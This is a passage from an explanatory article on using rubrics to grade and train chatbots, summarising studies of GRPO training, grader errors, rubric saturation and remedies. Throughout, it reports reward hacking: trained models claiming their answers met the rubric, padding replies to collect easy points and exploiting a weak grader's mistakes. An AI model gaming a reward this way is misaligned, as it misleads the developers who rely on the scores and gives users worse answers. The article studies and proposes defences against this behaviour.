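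Evaluators can combine the methods by using a rubric to reject unacceptable answers and comparisons to rank the rest. This would make sense if the survey by Chen and colleagues is right that rubrics separate poor answers from acceptable ones better than good answers from excellent ones. The many ties in *JudgmentBench* fit that pattern. The shop could use the rubric to remove replies containing invented rights, then have staff choose among the rest.

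Another option is to show the rubric to the people making the comparisons, as a reminder of what to look for, without having them add up points. Yang and colleagues suggest this, but the lawyers in their study didn't try it.

Comparisons can also expose gaps in a rubric. The manager could ask two colleagues to choose the better reply in 50 pairs without seeing the rubric, then use the rubric to score the same replies. Wherever the scores tied or were higher for the reply they had rejected, she would ask the colleagues for their reasons. A reason that came up repeatedly, such as "this one tells the customer where to send the laptop", could become a new criterion. She would then need new pairs to check whether the revised rubric agreed with the colleagues' choices more often.

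She should include pairs in which the weaker reply is longer. If her colleagues still choose the longer reply and can't point to anything useful in the extra text, she should leave the rubric as it is.

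## Do rubrics still measure quality once models are trained on them?

Training a chatbot on rubric scores makes it write more of whatever scored well. If some answers score well without being good, they become more common, and the rubric that measured the original model fairly may then badly overrate the trained one.

### From score to reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an answer key or a set of tests. For medical advice or an explanation, a grader can score the output against a rubric, and that score is used as the reward.

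A common method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same request. The model writes a group of answers, often eight or sixteen, and the grader scores each one. A program then calculates

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

and adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

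Suppose the shop's chatbot writes four replies to the laptop question, one like answer A, one like B and two like C. They score 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantage is +1.4 for A, −1.4 for B and 0 for each C. Over many training steps, the chatbot would write more replies like A and fewer like B.

Only score differences within the group affect training. Scoring every reply 0.1 too high therefore has no effect, but a grader that gives extra credit for a certain phrase makes that phrase more common in the model's replies.

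### Gains from rubric rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubric scores as training rewards for tasks without a single correct answer. They tried two designs. In the explicit design, the grader judges each criterion and a program adds up the weighted verdicts. In the implicit design, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single score.

The implicit design did best in Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards*. A model trained with it scored 0.3194 on a version of HealthBench, 28% higher than the 0.2489 scored by a model whose reward was a plain rating. The implicit design also matched or beat rewards based on reference answers written by experts.

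HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so a model could do well on it by learning what rubrics tend to reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes tests without rubrics. It reports results for the small model Qwen3-4B, trained separately for medicine, science, writing and dialogue using the ordinary weighted sum. The average over seven tests rose from 39.2 to 45.6. Scores rose from 41.1 to 44.7 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with fixed answers, but fell from 65.2 to 62.6 on the medical exam questions in MedQA.

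The quality of the rubrics also affects the result. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the rubrics their system generates, and it scored 4.5% better on HealthBench than after training on rubrics from Shen and colleagues' method.

### Points without better answers

The simplest way for a model to game a rubric is to say that it has met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that gained credit by claiming their answers were correct or complied with the rubric. The researchers searched for such phrases, and the flagged answers scored lower when a grader rescored them under instructions to give no credit for the claims alone and to quote supporting text.

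A model can also mention everything a criterion might ask for. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the trained model's answers were four times as long as the original model's. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to see a doctor in a long text. In another answer, the instruction to call 911 came after 2,165 characters.

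The weighted sum encourages models to collect easy points. Deciding how urgent a case is can earn as many points as reminding the patient to drink fluids, though the first takes medical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong and the second is easy to add to almost any answer.

Models also gain points from the grader's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) sorts into three types 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. Suppose a criterion requires the dose of a drug and its main side effect. In 36.0% of the cases, the grader accepted part of the requirement, such as the dose alone. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer only implied, such as accepting "watch for symptoms" as naming the side effect. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted something related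 but different, such as another side effect.

A rubric works much like a keyword check when it gives an answer points for mentioning the right topic, whether or not the answer says the right thing about it.

### Measuring the gap

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with two graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B had agreed on about 92% of both. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share, weighted by points, of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

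| Training grader | Subject | New credit that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker grader, the panel considered about two thirds of the new credit undeserved. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the score was still rising when training ended. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the 7-billion-parameter model.

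Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar split with newer models in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and regularly had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same test answers. On difficult HealthBench conversations, both graders' scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak.

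Claude is also an imperfect grader. A constant bias couldn't explain why its score fell while the other score rose, but its errors might change as the answers change. Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers. Those from late in the science training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit.

Developers use weak graders because they are cheaper. GPT-4o-mini, for example, cost a twentieth as much per token as Claude. Training requires a grade for every answer at every step, so it needs far more grades than an occasional check.

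### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

A better grader solves only part of the problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. This may be because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to criteria that forbid something or check whether statements are true. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and prohibition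 criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* isolates the effect of the criteria by using the same grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with two different sets. During training, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble the ones used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. Most of the drop came early, and in a repeat of the experiment, the score on the physician-agreed criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps.

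Graders without a rubric can disagree widely, so their verdicts need some caution. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the original model higher in 1.2% of comparisons, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 90.3%. Both favored the original model in medicine, but in writing both almost always favored the trained model, so training on rubrics doesn't always make answers worse. The evidence is also limited because the experiments used fairly small models and language models did the independent grading.

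### Meta's expert-aligned rubrics

Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta studied prose, where a grader's taste matters more than its knowledge of facts. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), they removed one section, such as the introduction, from good academic papers, had a model write a replacement, and then asked a model which version was better. The graders preferred the model's section to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each section, the model's version scored higher every time.

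The order of the two versions can't explain this, since the graders saw both orders. Length is also an unlikely explanation, because the writers had to keep close to the original length. The result shows a fault in the graders only if the experts' sections were better, which Li and colleagues assumed. They found that the first rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so a replacement that summarized the whole paper scored well, and an author who had deliberately left a detail for a later section lost points.

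Their remedy uses the experts' writing to correct the rubrics:

1. Collect expert passages and have the current model write its own versions.
2. Revise the instructions for generating rubrics until the expert passages score higher.
3. Train the model on the resulting rubrics.
4. Repeat with the improved model until the revision can no longer find a gap.

The revised rubrics rewarded concise writing that kept to the section's purpose. In a first test with 52 sections from 13 papers, the average expert score minus the average model score rose from −4.2 to +2.76 on papers not used in the revision.

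This method could also produce rubric scores that reflect who wrote a passage instead of how good it is. Li and colleagues told the model that revised the instructions to widen the gap for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", but telling it to do this doesn't guarantee that it did. People therefore have to judge the trained model's writing.

Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) counts 38 human judgements behind a Meta researcher's claim that the team had "solved" the problem. In 18 of them, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained Qwen3.5-27B to the untrained one 16 times. In the other 20, readers of stories preferred the trained model 19 times. These results are unlikely to be due to chance, but they show only that the model improved on its own earlier writing, not that it matched the experts.

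Training raised the model's score on Wikipedia articles from 2.7 to only 4.0, on a scale where human writing gets 10. GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without this training. Novaknown reports that Meta partly blames the limits of the model that graded the articles during training.

### When every answer gets full marks

A rubric is saturated when nearly all answers meet every criterion. It may still separate bad answers from good ones, but not good ones from excellent ones. Saturation also removes the reward signal for training. If all eight answers to a request score 1, none is above the average, so the model can't learn from their scores.

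For one model in *OPD Before RL*, the rubric couldn't separate the answers to 41.2% of requests after 600 steps. Rewards for something else, such as brevity, could still separate them.

Strict scoring rules can produce ties too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each rubric into a single all-or-nothing criterion, and about two thirds of the groups received identical rewards.

Full marks can also mean that the grader has become too easy to satisfy. Late in the medical run by Yang and colleagues, the model earned 98.0% on its training requests, while Claude scored it at 28.2% on the separate test. The test was harder, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the high training score clearly didn't mean that the model had mastered medical advice. Before writing harder criteria, a developer should have a stronger grader or a person check some of the answers that got full marks. If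 those answers don't deserve full marks, the developer should fix the grader first.

### Which remedies work?

A developer can keep some criteria and a second grader out of training and use them to decide when to stop. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, a developer going by Claude's scores would have stopped training near step 240, but one going by the training grader's score would have had no reason to stop. This method lets the developer find the best version of the model so far, but it doesn't improve the reward.

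Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. While training is working, the two probabilities move closer together. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

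Good evidence also supports using a stronger grader during training. A stronger grader reduced the loss in overall quality, judged without a rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

Yang and colleagues randomly leave out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every answer in a group. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is left out. Repeated criteria weaken this effect. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being left out, both copies of a repeated requirement are left out only a quarter of the time, so it helps to drop similar criteria together.

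Leaving out half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. But the best scores during training hardly differed in medicine, at 31.2% and 31.5%, so a developer who stopped training when the score peaked would have gained little in medicine from leaving criteria out. Leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none.

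In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping criteria and adding failure clauses, as described in the section on combining scores, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8. Having the grader read the whole list and give one mark did about as well, at 36.7. Both scores were still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Limiting length made answers 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) instead balances the rubric's dimensions during training, and reports that this reduced rubric hacking in chat, science and medicine.

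Most rubric weight rewards the presence of something, so penalties for false or irrelevant statements are an obvious addition, but there is little direct evidence that they help. Removing the failure clauses from the grouped criteria lowered the score by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding targeted penalties but didn't test them.

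As a model improves, its rubric needs harder criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues call this "headroom" and look for it by checking what a full-mark answer still lacks. But they reuse the same sample answers in each round of revision, so their 4.5% gain on HealthBench isn't evidence for renewing criteria during training. Meta's method does renew them, by comparing the experts' writing with that of the latest version of the model, but this works only while the experts write better than the model.

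Old criteria that every answer meets may still be worth keeping as checks. If the shop stopped testing for invented rights because its chatbot no longer invented any, it wouldn't notice if later training brought the fault back.

Ye and Benton (2026) train a model until it starts to exploit the reward, then stop, collect new feedback from experts and update the reward before continuing. The experts need to read only a few answers.

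Reviewers can sensibly start with high-scoring answers. In the final answers Yang and colleagues examined, the training grader wrongly rejected at most 3.1% of criteria, so nearly all its errors gave too much credit. Reviewers should read the answers before seeing the rubric or the scores, because a checklist could lead them to overlook the same faults the grader missed.
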